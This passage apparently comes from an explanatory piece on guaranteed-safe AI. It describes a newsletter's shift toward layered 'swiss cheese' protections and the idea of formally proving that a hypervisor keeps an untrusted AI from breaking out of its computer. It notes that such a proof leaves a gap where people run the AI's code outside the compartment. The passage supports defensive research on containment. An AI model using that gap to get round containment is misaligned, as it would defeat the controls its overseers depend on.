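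Some people who like the idea have shifted towards less ambitious work. In late 2025, the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) became *Can we secure AI with formal methods*. Its writer still likes the 2024 paper but calls it "very scifi" and sees more value in relatively easy, uncontroversial work that nobody does by default. The writer also dislikes the word "guarantee" because it doesn't suggest "swiss cheese", the idea of stacking imperfect layers of protection so that their holes don't line up.

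One such layer would be a proof that an AI system can't break out of the computer it runs on. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give the example of a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs in separate compartments. Proving that it securely contains an untrusted AI would require well-tested models of the processor, the programming language and the steps between them, but not of human biology. Several of these models exist, though each took a large group of researchers many years. The theorem would not cover what people do with the AI's output, such as running its code on a computer outside the compartment.
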